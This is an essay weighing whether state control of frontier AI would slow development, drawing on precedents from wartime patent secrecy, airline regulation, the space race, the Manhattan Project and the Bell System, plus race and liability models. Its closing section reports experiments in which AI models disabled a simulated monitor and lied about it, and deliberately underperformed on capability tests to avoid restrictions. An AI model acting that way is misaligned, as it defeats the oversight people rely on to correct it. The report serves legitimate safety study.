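Thierer expects officials with a say over AI companies to use it for purposes unrelated to technology. He cites reports by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that found state-owned companies suffer from political interference and can become channels for patronage. Officials can also do damage by rewarding the wrong thing. Frey writes that local officials in China pursued patent counts and got a flood of low-value patents.

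The June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI give some support to the claim that government control would slow AI down. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) complained of "random unqualified officials banning and unbanning products with no process or transparency". A company in this position has good reason to divert time from its models to its relations with the White House.

This complaint is mostly about arbitrary power, which can be limited without leaving developers alone. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* accepted that government control of models such as Mythos was not necessarily bad, but objected to controls with no basis in law. Khanna would rather have the state act as a referee and set up sandboxes, controlled settings where companies can try out new tools. A published threshold that a court can enforce gives officials less room for favours than a private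 phone call.

Supporters of public ownership answer that private companies have distorted aims of their own. Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the market co-opted the founders of both companies, who had distrusted corporate AI. This may be a good reason to want different owners, but it does little to answer the claim that government control would slow AI down. The pursuit of profit usually gives a company a reason to build quickly, even though it may also lead the company to build the wrong things.

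### Money and staff

A government that frightened investors away from AI could not easily make up the lost funding. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026) gives the capital spending plans for 2026 as about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. Together that is up to $740 billion, roughly a tenth of total US federal spending. A national project would not have to match that total, because much of the money pays for data centres that serve customers.

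Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, on how government control might slow AI down. Ball says developers have only a short time to recover the cost of a model before competitors catch up and prices fall, so every week of delay hurts them. He adds that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve the hundred companies a government allows in. Ball now has a stake in this, since he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he was going to work for OpenAI, one of the companies affected.

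His point about delay depends on who has to wait. If a model would normally earn most of its money in six months, delaying only its maker by three weeks removes more than a tenth of that time. If every developer waits three weeks, competing models also arrive three weeks later, and each company keeps its six months. The June 2026 controls applied to particular companies, so they were the more damaging kind. Even so, investors did not pull out, and by late October Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). Much of that money was probably committed before June, and investors might react differently to controls that lasted for years.

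Governments are at a bigger disadvantage in hiring. Top researchers earn tens of millions of dollars a year, as Cowen points out in TBPN Digest's report. Most federal civil servants cannot earn more than about $200,000, so a researcher earning $20 million would take a 99% pay cut to join them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has $15 million a year, which would not cover that researcher's current pay.

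Higher salaries might not be enough to staff a public AI developer. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, considers staffing the biggest obstacle to such a developer and rejects the idea that a government could solve it with "a bigger check". Lockwood, in *The national security case for public AI*, equally scorns the hope that people will work for less because they believe in the mission. Nationality rules can shrink the supply of staff further. In June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's newest models, and Evans notes that those employees include some of its founders.

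A state can avoid most of this hiring problem by leaving researchers on a company's payroll, as the US government does with the engineers at its arms manufacturers. The problem is therefore most serious for a laboratory inside a ministry. It also affects licensing, because an agency with too few experts will take longer to review each model. But fees from developers could pay for more staff, as drug companies' fees did at the FDA.

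### Slowing or stagnation?

Suppose new rules halve the speed of AI development for five years, and then it returns to normal. AI will be two and a half years behind where it would have been, and it will stay that far behind. If the rules halve the speed permanently, the gap will keep growing.

| Years from now | Years behind after five years at half speed | Years behind if half speed is permanent |
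|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 25 |

For the first five years the two cases look the same, so no one could tell from the pace of progress alone which one a new law had caused. If progress would otherwise have been accelerating, being two and a half years behind means missing more as time goes on, but the delay for each advance stays the same.

A review before each release can cause either a fixed delay or one that grows. Suppose a company releases a model every six months and must wait a month for approval each time. If it works on the next model while it waits, every model comes out a month late, but the delay doesn't grow. If it can't begin the next model until the last one is on sale, because it needs the income or the users' reports, each cycle takes seven months instead of six, and after ten years the company is about 17 months behind.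 Developers usually work on several models at once, so a month's review should mostly cause a fixed delay.

The other claims also involve either a delay or a lasting slowdown. If a new law scares investors off until they understand it, the result is a delay. A regulator that protects the same companies for decades, or a single project that never tries the alternatives, could lower the rate of progress for as long as the arrangement lasts. Cowen shares Bostrom's fear that a pause might never end, and adds that nobody has said what proof would allow development to resume. A law with an expiry date, or one that states in advance which tests a model must pass, would make an endless pause less likely.

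Thierer and Cowen's stagnation argument is also hard to reconcile with their warning that rivals will take the lead if the United States restricts its developers. Losing the lead could be very bad for the United States, but rivals can only overtake it if they keep making progress, so the technology itself would not stagnate. American controls would still slow worldwide progress somewhat, because so many of the leading developers are American. Worldwide stagnation would require the other leading countries to hold back as well, for decades.

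## What happened when states controlled earlier technologies?

Economists have measured how some forms of state control over earlier technologies affected later invention and productivity, and the results are mixed. American secrecy orders and airline regulation held companies back, while American research contracts in the Second World War gave some regions a lead in invention that lasted for decades. Soviet computing and the Manhattan Project come up just as often in arguments about AI, but the evidence on them is historical narrative rather than measured effects.

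### Secret patents

In July 1940 Congress let the US Patent Office order inventors to keep secret any invention whose disclosure might harm national defence. An inventor who received such an order got no patent, could not appeal, could not reveal the invention without permission, and from 1941 risked two years in prison. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, puts the number of orders at more than 11,000, about one for every 25 applications. At the height of the war, the office put between a quarter and a third of all patents in computing and communications, which included radar, under secrecy orders.

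The procedure leaned towards secrecy. Any one of four agencies could impose an order, but all four had to agree before the office lifted it, which took two to six months. An account from 1945 describes a "natural tendency" to play it safe and leave orders in place.

Gross compares inventions kept secret for different lengths of time, because officials had picked out the more important inventions and a simple comparison of secret patents with open ones would mislead. The office cancelled nearly all its secrecy orders in November 1945. By then, secret patents filed in 1940 had been hidden for up to five years, and those filed in 1945 for only a few months. He measures each group against open patents from the same field and year. Among firms without a war research contract, later inventors' patents were nearly 15% more likely to cite the briefly hidden inventions than the long-hidden ones. The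 gap was largest among patents filed three or four years afterwards and then faded. Secrecy seems to have delayed the work that built on these inventions, but not to have caused the inventions to be forgotten.

The firms took longer to recover. Those with a large share of their applications under secrecy orders were more likely to stop patenting in the affected field. This effect was still visible in 1960 and came mainly from small firms and firms without a government customer. Gross also searched the catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical company. About 10% of the new chemical terms from ordinary patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but almost none of those from secret patents did. The difference had disappeared by 1949.

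Firms with war research contracts had no detectable loss of later citations. They could ask permission to share their inventions with military suppliers, and they had a buyer for their work. The secrecy policy also achieved its purpose, since words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents became more common in books and other patents only from 1945.

Patent records cannot show whether a firm stopped inventing or just stopped applying for patents. Gross leans towards the first explanation because small firms reacted most, and he would expect mainly large firms to switch to trade secrets.

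### Air fares and routes

From 1938 the US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what price. It began to relax its control in 1976, and in 1978 Congress passed a law to end it. *Airline Productivity under Deregulation*, by Caves, Christensen and Tretheway, compares airline productivity before and after the controls began to loosen. It measures productivity as total output, such as passenger-miles and freight, divided by total inputs, including labour, fuel and aircraft. Productivity grew by 2.8% a year from 1970 to 1975 and by 5.1% a year from 1976 to 1980.

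This is a before-and-after comparison, with no estimate of what would have happened under continued regulation. Caves and colleagues answer the obvious objections by pointing out that aircraft changed little in the late 1970s and that 1970, 1975 and 1980 were all recession years. While federal regulation was in force, airlines that flew only within California were exempt from its fare controls and charged about half as much as the regulated airlines.

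Most of the improvement came from using existing aircraft better. Airlines sold discount tickets to people who would otherwise have stayed home, and they bought fewer new planes. Kahn, who led the board during the reform, reports that the share of seats filled rose from an average of 52.6% in the ten years before 1978 to 61.0% in the twelve years after. The average number of seats per plane rose from about 137 in 1977 to 153 in 1988. Together these figures imply roughly 30% more passengers on a typical flight.

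Filling empty seats raises an airline's productivity only once. The burst of growth after deregulation therefore shows that regulation had kept productivity lower than it could have been, but not that it had permanently slowed invention. In the terms used for AI, the damage looks more like a fixed delay than stagnation.

Deregulation also had costs for the industry. Borenstein (2011), in *On the Persistent Financial Losses of U.S. Airlines*, reports that US airlines lost nearly $60 billion in domestic markets over the next three decades, and calls the losses a puzzle. Yet Borenstein and Rose (2014), in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, found little reason to second-guess the reform.

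The reform left safety regulation in place, and an American airline still needs a safety certificate before it can carry passengers. The airline record therefore provides little evidence about the effects of a licence that only tests whether a product is safe.

### Soviet computers

After Sputnik, many Western observers thought central planning might outperform markets in technology. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev backed a new electronics centre at Zelenograd, on the edge of Moscow, but it failed. The country had plenty of scientists, so Frey attributes the failure to how officials ran the centre. The government in Moscow set the programme and had no competing firms against which to judge a factory's performance. Frey contrasts Zelenograd with the many experiments of Silicon Valley.

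In the late 1960s the Soviet government also decided that its main line of computers should copy IBM's System/360, which was already on sale in the West. The decision gave Soviet users access to a lot of existing software. But it also committed the country to following a rival's design several years behind, and took resources from Soviet engineers with their own designs. A company could have made the same mistake, but in a market its decision would not have bound other companies.

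Frey does not measure the effect of state control, and doing so would be hard because the Soviet Union differed from the United States in almost every respect and Western export controls restricted its access to advanced computers. The American industry also had state money, since the US military and NASA bought nearly all of the first integrated circuits. But American engineers, unlike Soviet ones, were free to leave and start a competing firm.

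One piece of evidence favours Soviet planning. Kantor and Whalley (2023), in the working-paper version of *Moonshot*, cite research by Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia, who found that the "science cities" the Soviet state built for military and space work are more productive and innovative today than comparable places. Concentrating scientists in one town can apparently have lasting benefits, even if the system around it fails.

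### Wartime research contracts

In 1940 the US government funded very little research outside agriculture. Over the next five years its new Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. The work included radar, mass-produced penicillin, early computing and treatments for malaria. At the peak, government-funded research produced nearly one in eight American patents.

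Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, compared "clusters", each a single field of technology in one county, with and without OSRD funding. The two groups had followed similar trends before the war, but by 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than the unfunded ones. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the centre of radar research, electronics patenting in 1960 was ten times its pre-war level.

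The growth came from other firms moving in or starting up nearby, and from inventors benefiting from one another's presence. It did not come from the wartime contractors' own later patents or from inventions that built directly on OSRD work, and it did not depend on continued government funding of the same places.

Some counties could still have gained at the expense of others, so Gross and Sampat also compared countries. In the fields with the most OSRD funding, patenting in the United States rose over 50% more after the war than patenting in Britain and France. This helps rule out that OSRD had simply picked fields that were about to boom everywhere. The evidence is weaker if the war damaged European electronics more than other European industries, and the comparison cannot exclude that.

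The US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) controlled research only in a limited sense. It chose the problems, funded the work, and connected researchers with manufacturers and soldiers. Universities and companies did most of the research, many of them kept the patents, and nobody needed OSRD's permission to work on something else. OSRD acted more like a large customer than a licensing authority, so its success supports public funding more than national control.

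Senator Harley Kilgore complained during the war that the contracts went mostly to big companies and a handful of universities. Gross and Sampat think the later concentration of invention supports his complaint. They also doubt how far their results apply today, because the research system is now much larger and more global, and many later attempts to create technology hubs have disappointed.

### The race to the Moon

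People who want the state to direct a technology usually take the US space programme as their model. In May 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon, and NASA landed two there in July 1969. NASA's budget rose from about $7 billion in 1961 to about $51 billion in 1966 (in 2021 dollars), when it was 4.4% of federal spending. Contractors employed about ten times as many people on the programme as NASA did.

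Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, tested whether this money made the wider economy more innovative. Because NASA tended to hire firms that were already promising, they had to separate its effect from the firms' existing promise. They used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to identify the skills a space programme needed, then searched American patents from before 1958 to find the industries in each county that already had those skills. They compared the later growth of these industries with that of others, up to 1992.

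Employment, output and capital grew by 35% to 50% in the industries that received the money, Kantor said in *Technological spillovers* (2025), an American Economic Association interview about the paper. But other industries in the same county did not benefit, nor did neighbouring counties. Firms got bigger without becoming much more productive. Each dollar spent raised output by about 30 cents. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor teaches, gives 60 to 80 cents as the typical figure for government spending.

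This estimate is less certain than the finding of no spillovers. In the 2023 working paper, Kantor and Whalley had put the gain at $1.60 for each dollar. Even with that figure, they concluded that space spending did about as much for the economy as other government spending, and they found no local spillovers. They also warned that their method misses benefits outside manufacturing, benefits abroad, and benefits from universities or NASA's own laboratories.

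Kantor argues that the programme combined existing ideas and sped up their development, but produced few new ones. It reached the Moon much sooner than private companies would have, if they had gone at all. This is evidence that a state can speed up progress towards a chosen target, but only weak evidence that doing so speeds up technology in general.

The evidence on federal science spending as a whole is more favourable. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) examined changes in five large agencies' research budgets since the Second World War, using only those that were neither expected nor a response to the economy. A 1% increase in the government's stock of civilian research raised business productivity by about 0.2% after 8 to 15 years. They estimate the return at 140% to 210%, far higher than for public infrastructure. They found little evidence of lasting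 gains from defence research.

Much of the extra civilian money went to NASA, which seems to conflict with the finding that its contractors generated few spillovers. Both results can be true if the benefits came from university science or spread across the whole country, because a comparison of local manufacturers would miss them. Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest that secrecy might explain the weak result for defence. But defence money also pays for more product development and less basic research, and its benefits may take longer than 15 years to appear. They mention a study of rich countries by Moretti and colleagues that did find productivity gains from defence research.

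### The bomb and the atomic monopoly

The Manhattan Project is the closest precedent for a centralised AI project. The US Army took charge of atomic bomb work in 1942 and tested the first bomb in July 1945, at a cost of about $2 billion then. The project combined state money, a single goal, extreme secrecy and a complete monopoly. Few people would call it slow, but we can't compare its speed with that of private competition because no country tried to build a bomb that way.

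The Manhattan Project's leaders avoided one of the main weaknesses of a single project by paying for several approaches at once. They built plants to enrich uranium by three methods and reactors to make plutonium. When the simplest bomb design turned out not to work with plutonium in 1944, the Los Alamos laboratory switched to another that a small group had already been studying. Private companies such as Du Pont built and ran many of the plants. The project could afford this duplication because the government was willing to pay almost anything for one result.

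Despite strict secrecy, Soviet spies obtained the plutonium bomb's design, and the Soviet Union, the main postwar rival of the United States, tested a close copy in August 1949. Gross leaves the Manhattan Project's patents out of his main analysis because the general release of secrecy orders in November 1945 did not apply to them. Fewer than 800 orders remained in force at the end of 1945, most of them on nuclear energy.

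Congress seemed to make the government's monopoly on nuclear technology permanent with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, owned all fissile material and nearly every plant that could produce it. Private companies could work as its contractors but could not own a reactor that produced such material, and information about nuclear technology was secret as soon as anyone thought of it. In 1954 Congress let companies patent civilian inventions and build and own reactors under a licence, but the government owned the fuel until 1964.

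The record does not settle whether the monopoly held back nuclear power for eight years. Under the monopoly, an experimental American reactor produced electricity in 1951, and the navy launched a nuclear submarine in January 1954. The Soviet Union in 1954 and Britain in 1956 were the first countries to supply nuclear electricity to a public grid, both through state programmes. The United States followed in 1957 with a plant that the government largely paid for, based on a naval reactor design.

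Opening the field in 1954 did not immediately bring in private money either. Companies feared the cost of an accident, and in 1957 Congress limited their liability. The first large American nuclear plant built without government funding began operating in 1960. The 1954 law may have been necessary for a private industry but was not enough to create one, and nobody has measured how much earlier one would have appeared without the monopoly.

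### Bell's patents

The American telephone system was a private monopoly regulated by the government. In 1956 AT&T and its subsidiaries, known together as the Bell System, controlled 98% of long-distance facilities and made over 90% of telephone equipment. Their research arm, Bell Labs, employed about 1% of the country's scientists and engineers and had invented the transistor and the solar cell.

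The government had sued in 1949 to break up Bell. The Defense Department lobbied against a breakup because it considered Bell vital to national defence, and the two sides settled in 1956. Bell stayed whole but had to license all its existing patents free of charge and keep out of other industries. The settlement opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of those in force in the United States.

To measure follow-on invention, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, counted how often other companies' patents cited Bell's and compared this with citations of similar patents owned by others. Over the first five years, the decree raised follow-on invention by 17%. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors, but about 6% among large, old companies. Bell's own follow-on invention fell somewhat, but by less than other companies' rose. In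 the published article, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) describe the overall increase as lasting.

There was no increase in telecommunications, the market the lawsuit was about. Bell's telephone companies still bought their equipment from Bell's own factory and refused to connect telephones others made. A competitor could now use Bell's inventions for free but had no one to sell to. In electronics and other fields, where Bell did not control the customers, newcomers made good use of the patents. Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, considered the lawsuit one of the most important events in the history of the commercial chip industry.

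Bell Labs was extraordinarily inventive while it was part of a monopoly, which critics of monopoly would not usually expect. The case still counts against monopoly, because the monopoly limited what other people could do with those inventions, and it took state power to remove some of the limits.

### Does one pattern fit?

A natural reading of these cases is that state money and clear goals help innovation, while secrecy, closed entry and monopoly hurt it.

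| Case | State money and a clear goal | Secrecy | Closed entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret patents of firms without war contracts | No | Yes | No | Less follow-on invention for several years |
| Secret patents of war contractors | Yes | Yes | No | No detectable loss |
| Wartime research contracts | Yes | Often, until 1945 | No | 40–50% more patents a year by 1970 |
| Space race | Yes | Partly | No | Goal reached, few wider gains |
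| Manhattan Project | Yes | Yes | Yes | Goal reached in about three years |
| Soviet computing | Yes | Partly | Yes | Fell behind the West |
| Regulated airlines | No | No | Yes | Slower productivity growth than after deregulation |
| Bell System before 1956 | Some | No | Yes | Major inventions, but less use of them by others |

The pattern fits the airlines, the wartime contracts and the firms that received secrecy orders without compensation. It doesn't fit the Manhattan Project, which succeeded despite every supposed handicap, or the space race, which did little for the wider economy even though it had every supposed advantage. The war contractors' work on radar and electronics is another exception, since those fields were among the most heavily classified of the war and among those that flourished most after it.

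These cases better support the narrower claim that a state with enough money can reach a well-defined goal quickly, even in secret and without competitors. Whether the rest of the economy gains depends largely on whether other people may use the results and have customers for what they make from them. The electronics firms of the 1950s had both permission and customers, as did the start-ups that used Bell's patents outside telecommunications. Bell's would-be competitors in telephones could use its patents for free but had no customers. NASA is a partial exception, since much of its technology was open to others but still spread little, perhaps because few people outside the space industry needed it.

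Soviet computing also fits this claim. The planners achieved the well-defined goal of copying a known machine, but nobody in 1970 could have specified the goal of inventing the personal computer.

These studies also deal mostly with temporary control, because economists can measure an effect most easily when a policy starts or stops abruptly, as the secrecy orders and research contracts did in 1945. Economists know much less about permanent control, which people who fear stagnation worry about most. The Soviet case is the only long-lasting one that resembles what they fear, and it has the weakest evidence.

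### How AI differs

OSRD's money mattered so much partly because hardly anyone else was paying for such research. Frontier AI already has plenty of private funding. After adjusting for inflation, Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 alone is about twenty times what OSRD spent in the whole war and more than three times NASA's budget in its peak year. A government would have to spend enormous sums to speed up the training of frontier models. It could make more difference by funding research that companies neglect, such as safety work.

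When the army took charge of atomic energy in 1942, there was no atomic industry to disrupt. A state that took over frontier AI would take control of companies that already have private investors, products and competitors. The nearest precedents are government control of the airlines and the sealing of inventors' patents, and both did measurable harm.

Secrecy also costs more when a technology has a commercial market. A bomb or a Moon rocket has one customer, the government, which can pay for it without disclosing how it works. Frontier AI developers sell mainly to businesses and the public, so they are more like the firms that secrecy orders hurt most than the war contractors that escaped harm. A government could reduce the damage by buying enough from them, but it would need to replace the income from products that hundreds of millions of people use.

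Methods also spread faster in AI than they did in the 1940s. The Soviet Union needed four years to match the first American bomb, even with stolen designs, because it had to build reactors and find uranium. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length and kept the method secret. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and described how it was trained. Chips are harder to copy than methods, so a shortage of computing power can still hold a rival back.

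The speed of AI development would make a wartime-style secrecy order less effective and more harmful. For inventions filed in 1940 and 1941, secrecy orders added about two and a half years to the wait for a patent. In AI, foreign rivals might independently discover a secret method long before that much time had passed, while domestic companies that obeyed the order would miss several generations of models.

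The benefits of state funding have been slow to arrive. The wartime clusters were still pulling ahead in 1970, and Fieldhouse and Mertens find productivity gains only after 8 to 15 years. A government might have to decide within months whether to release a dangerous model, so how quickly states have reached fixed goals is more relevant to that decision than how their research later affected growth.

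## What makes free development dangerous?

Even careful and well-meaning private developers probably wouldn't make the choices society would want, which could give a government reason to overrule them. A company that releases a new model collects the profit, while most of the loss from a catastrophe would fall on people with no stake in the company. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that waits may lose its customers to one that doesn't. How much this matters depends on how likely a catastrophe is. The evidence on that is thin, and experts disagree widely.

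### The developer's loss and everyone else's

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the United States. Its shareholders can lose no more money than the company is worth, so their expected loss is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. At Jones's figure of $10 million a life, a 1% risk of death is an expected loss of $100,000 per person, or $33 trillion for 330 million Americans. That is 3,300 times the shareholders' expected loss. Even if a life were worth a hundredth as much, the public's expected loss would be 33 times the shareholders'.

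Developers don't capture all the benefits either. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations. If that share holds for AI, a model that earns its developer $20 billion is worth $1 trillion to society. The developer gains by releasing it, since $20 billion exceeds its own expected loss of $10 billion, but society should refuse, because the public's benefit wouldn't cover its expected loss until the developer's profit reached $660 billion. When a model carries no such risk, the developer invests too little, because it receives only a fiftieth of the benefit. This argument against free development therefore applies almost only to models that could cause a catastrophe.

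Executives and shareholders would die in the catastrophe too, and the sum above counts only their money. Even so, each of them weighs only their own life against a personal gain. Very rich people would want far more than $100,000 to accept a 1% risk of death, but a founder's shares can be worth billions.

A developer that cares about the public may still release a risky model because it expects others to. For example, it might think its own model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and that a less careful rival will soon release one with a 10% chance. By its own estimates, releasing first would halve the risk if that stopped the rival. The rival may reason the same way, and then both hurry even though the public would be safer if both waited. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the heads of the leading companies seem to believe that whoever wins will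 decide humanity's fate. That belief gives them a moral reason to hurry as well as a financial one.

Free development is also dangerous because developers can make honest mistakes. Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, and each of five developers has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If they judge independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one releases it. Independent attempts help when society needs one good idea, as Frey argues, but they also make disaster more likely when a single bad decision can cause it.

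The market gives developers a reason to prevent some kinds of harm. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, gives the example of chatbots that invent facts. Customers notice and avoid using such models for important work, so whoever solves the problem will win business. A precaution against a disaster that may never happen brings no such reward, and it may even help competitors, who can copy a safety method without having paid for the research.

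### Why liability cannot close the gap

Holding a developer liable for whatever harm it causes would make it weigh the full $33 trillion only if it could pay that much. At $10 million a life, a $1 trillion company is bankrupt after 100,000 deaths, so a disaster that kills ten million people costs its shareholders no more than one that kills 100,000. Insurance barely helps, since Trout estimates that any company can buy at most around $20 billion of coverage, enough for 2,000 deaths.

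Liability might work for a smaller disaster. Trout found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could easily pay $20 billion in damages, while several start-ups probably could not. His figures date from 2025, and the leading start-ups have grown a lot since. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026.

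Trout was surprised to conclude that companies' inability to pay for a major accident was not the main problem. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of one, because the race for the market and the neglect of rare disasters influence them more. This is only an intuition, but it fits the beliefs he describes, since someone who thinks the future of humanity is at stake will not give a lawsuit much attention.

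Victims would also have trouble proving their case. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that responsibility may be divided among the developer, the company that built a product on the model, the business that deployed it and the user. Developers keep much of the evidence about their design choices private.

As a partial solution, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that when an AI causes a modest accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts add punitive damages for the larger risk. Developers would then pay for dangerous behaviour before a catastrophe left them unable to pay or the courts unable to function. The proposal depends on a smaller accident happening first, and on a judge recognising how much worse it could have been.

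### A race between developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, work out how far competition might push developers to cut precautions. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. The model has four quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
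- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team's utility is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster.

Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and all choose the same *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε × *s* × *e* ÷ µ. But it had a chance of 1 ÷ *n* of winning anyway, and in that event its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε ÷ *n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

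*s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. With five teams, enmity of 1 and µ of 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with µ set to 2, so the range of capabilities is twice as wide as the most a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

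| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams make a disaster more likely throughout the table, and less enmity makes it less likely. Teams that know only their own capability cut precautions if they are weak, hoping to catch up. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival has to cut precautions too, since the rival could otherwise overtake it by taking more risk. The leader's safety level is then its lead divided by the level of enmity. With enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%.

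Adding teams can also lower the chance of disaster. If capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams that cut corners rarely win, and they win even less often when there are many teams. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

Today's developers are closest to the bottom row, because testers publish rankings of new AI systems soon after release, although companies can keep their best systems to themselves. The result doesn't apply directly to disclosure laws like California's, which make companies publish their precautions, because the model covers only information about capability. A company that can see its rivals taking care may feel less pressure to cut corners.

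The percentages illustrate how the model works and are not estimates of real risk. In the model, the winner takes everything, each team chooses once, and every precaution slows a team down. Real developers compete year after year, and work that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell. The general mechanism is still plausible. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. When the largest developers endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, each still had reason to fear slowing down alone. The same logic may apply to rival states.

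### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The race model is built on the assumption that the technology is dangerous. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks whether some technology is bound to be dangerous enough to ruin a civilisation that develops freely. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may also be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

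Bostrom imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery. A ban on physics research would have failed, either through leaks or in other countries, and a few people would eventually have used the method out of hatred, greed or curiosity. Humanity escaped this, by luck in his view, because a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make.

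Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, the world has no dependable way to solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would accept mass destruction. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade.

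Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability. The AI examples in the table are not his.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | A possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from household materials | A freely available model guides novices in making a deadly virus |
| 2a | Powerful actors have reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation | Rivals rush to launch a superintelligence they may not control |
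| 2b | Many people gain from acts that each do slight damage | A far more severe version of global warming | Companies hand decisions to AI one by one until people cannot take them back |
| 0 | Everyone agrees to proceed, and a hidden danger destroys them | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into exotic matter | Developers and governments all approve a system with a flaw their tests missed |

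Competition causes the type 2 cases, so the argument against free development applies most directly to them. State control would not remove the type 0 cases, because officials can miscalculate too. In 1954, American government scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion.

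Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He rejects halting all technological development because that would be permanent stagnation, a kind of existential catastrophe he had described in 2013. A general defence would require far more effective policing and global governance. He thinks a defence against type 1 would require constant surveillance of everyone in the world.

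The economist Robin Hanson doubts that mass destruction is becoming easier for small groups, and warns against relying too heavily on governance (Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*). His warning is serious because a world government with total surveillance could become a permanent dictatorship. The vulnerable world hypothesis is also hard to test because it sets no date. However many safe technologies people invent, the next one might be catastrophic. The hypothesis is a reason to check individual technologies for these four dangers, but it is not evidence that AI has any of them.

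### What tests of current AI show

Bengio and colleagues, drawing on more than 100 experts and evidence published before December 2025, wrote that AI would need three things to escape human control permanently: the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. They concluded that current systems were not yet capable enough to undermine control, but that their capabilities were improving.

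In laboratory experiments, AI models have evaded human oversight in crude ways. Some that were told to pursue a goal "at all costs" switched off a simulated monitoring system and then gave false answers about it. Others scored worse than they could on tests of dangerous abilities after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. Researchers set up these situations deliberately, so the results show what models can do under pressure but give little evidence of how often they would do it in ordinary use. The results also weaken the evidence from safety tests in general, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

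Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. That limit was reassuring, but a year later agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These precautions don't establish whether the models would have helped enough to matter.

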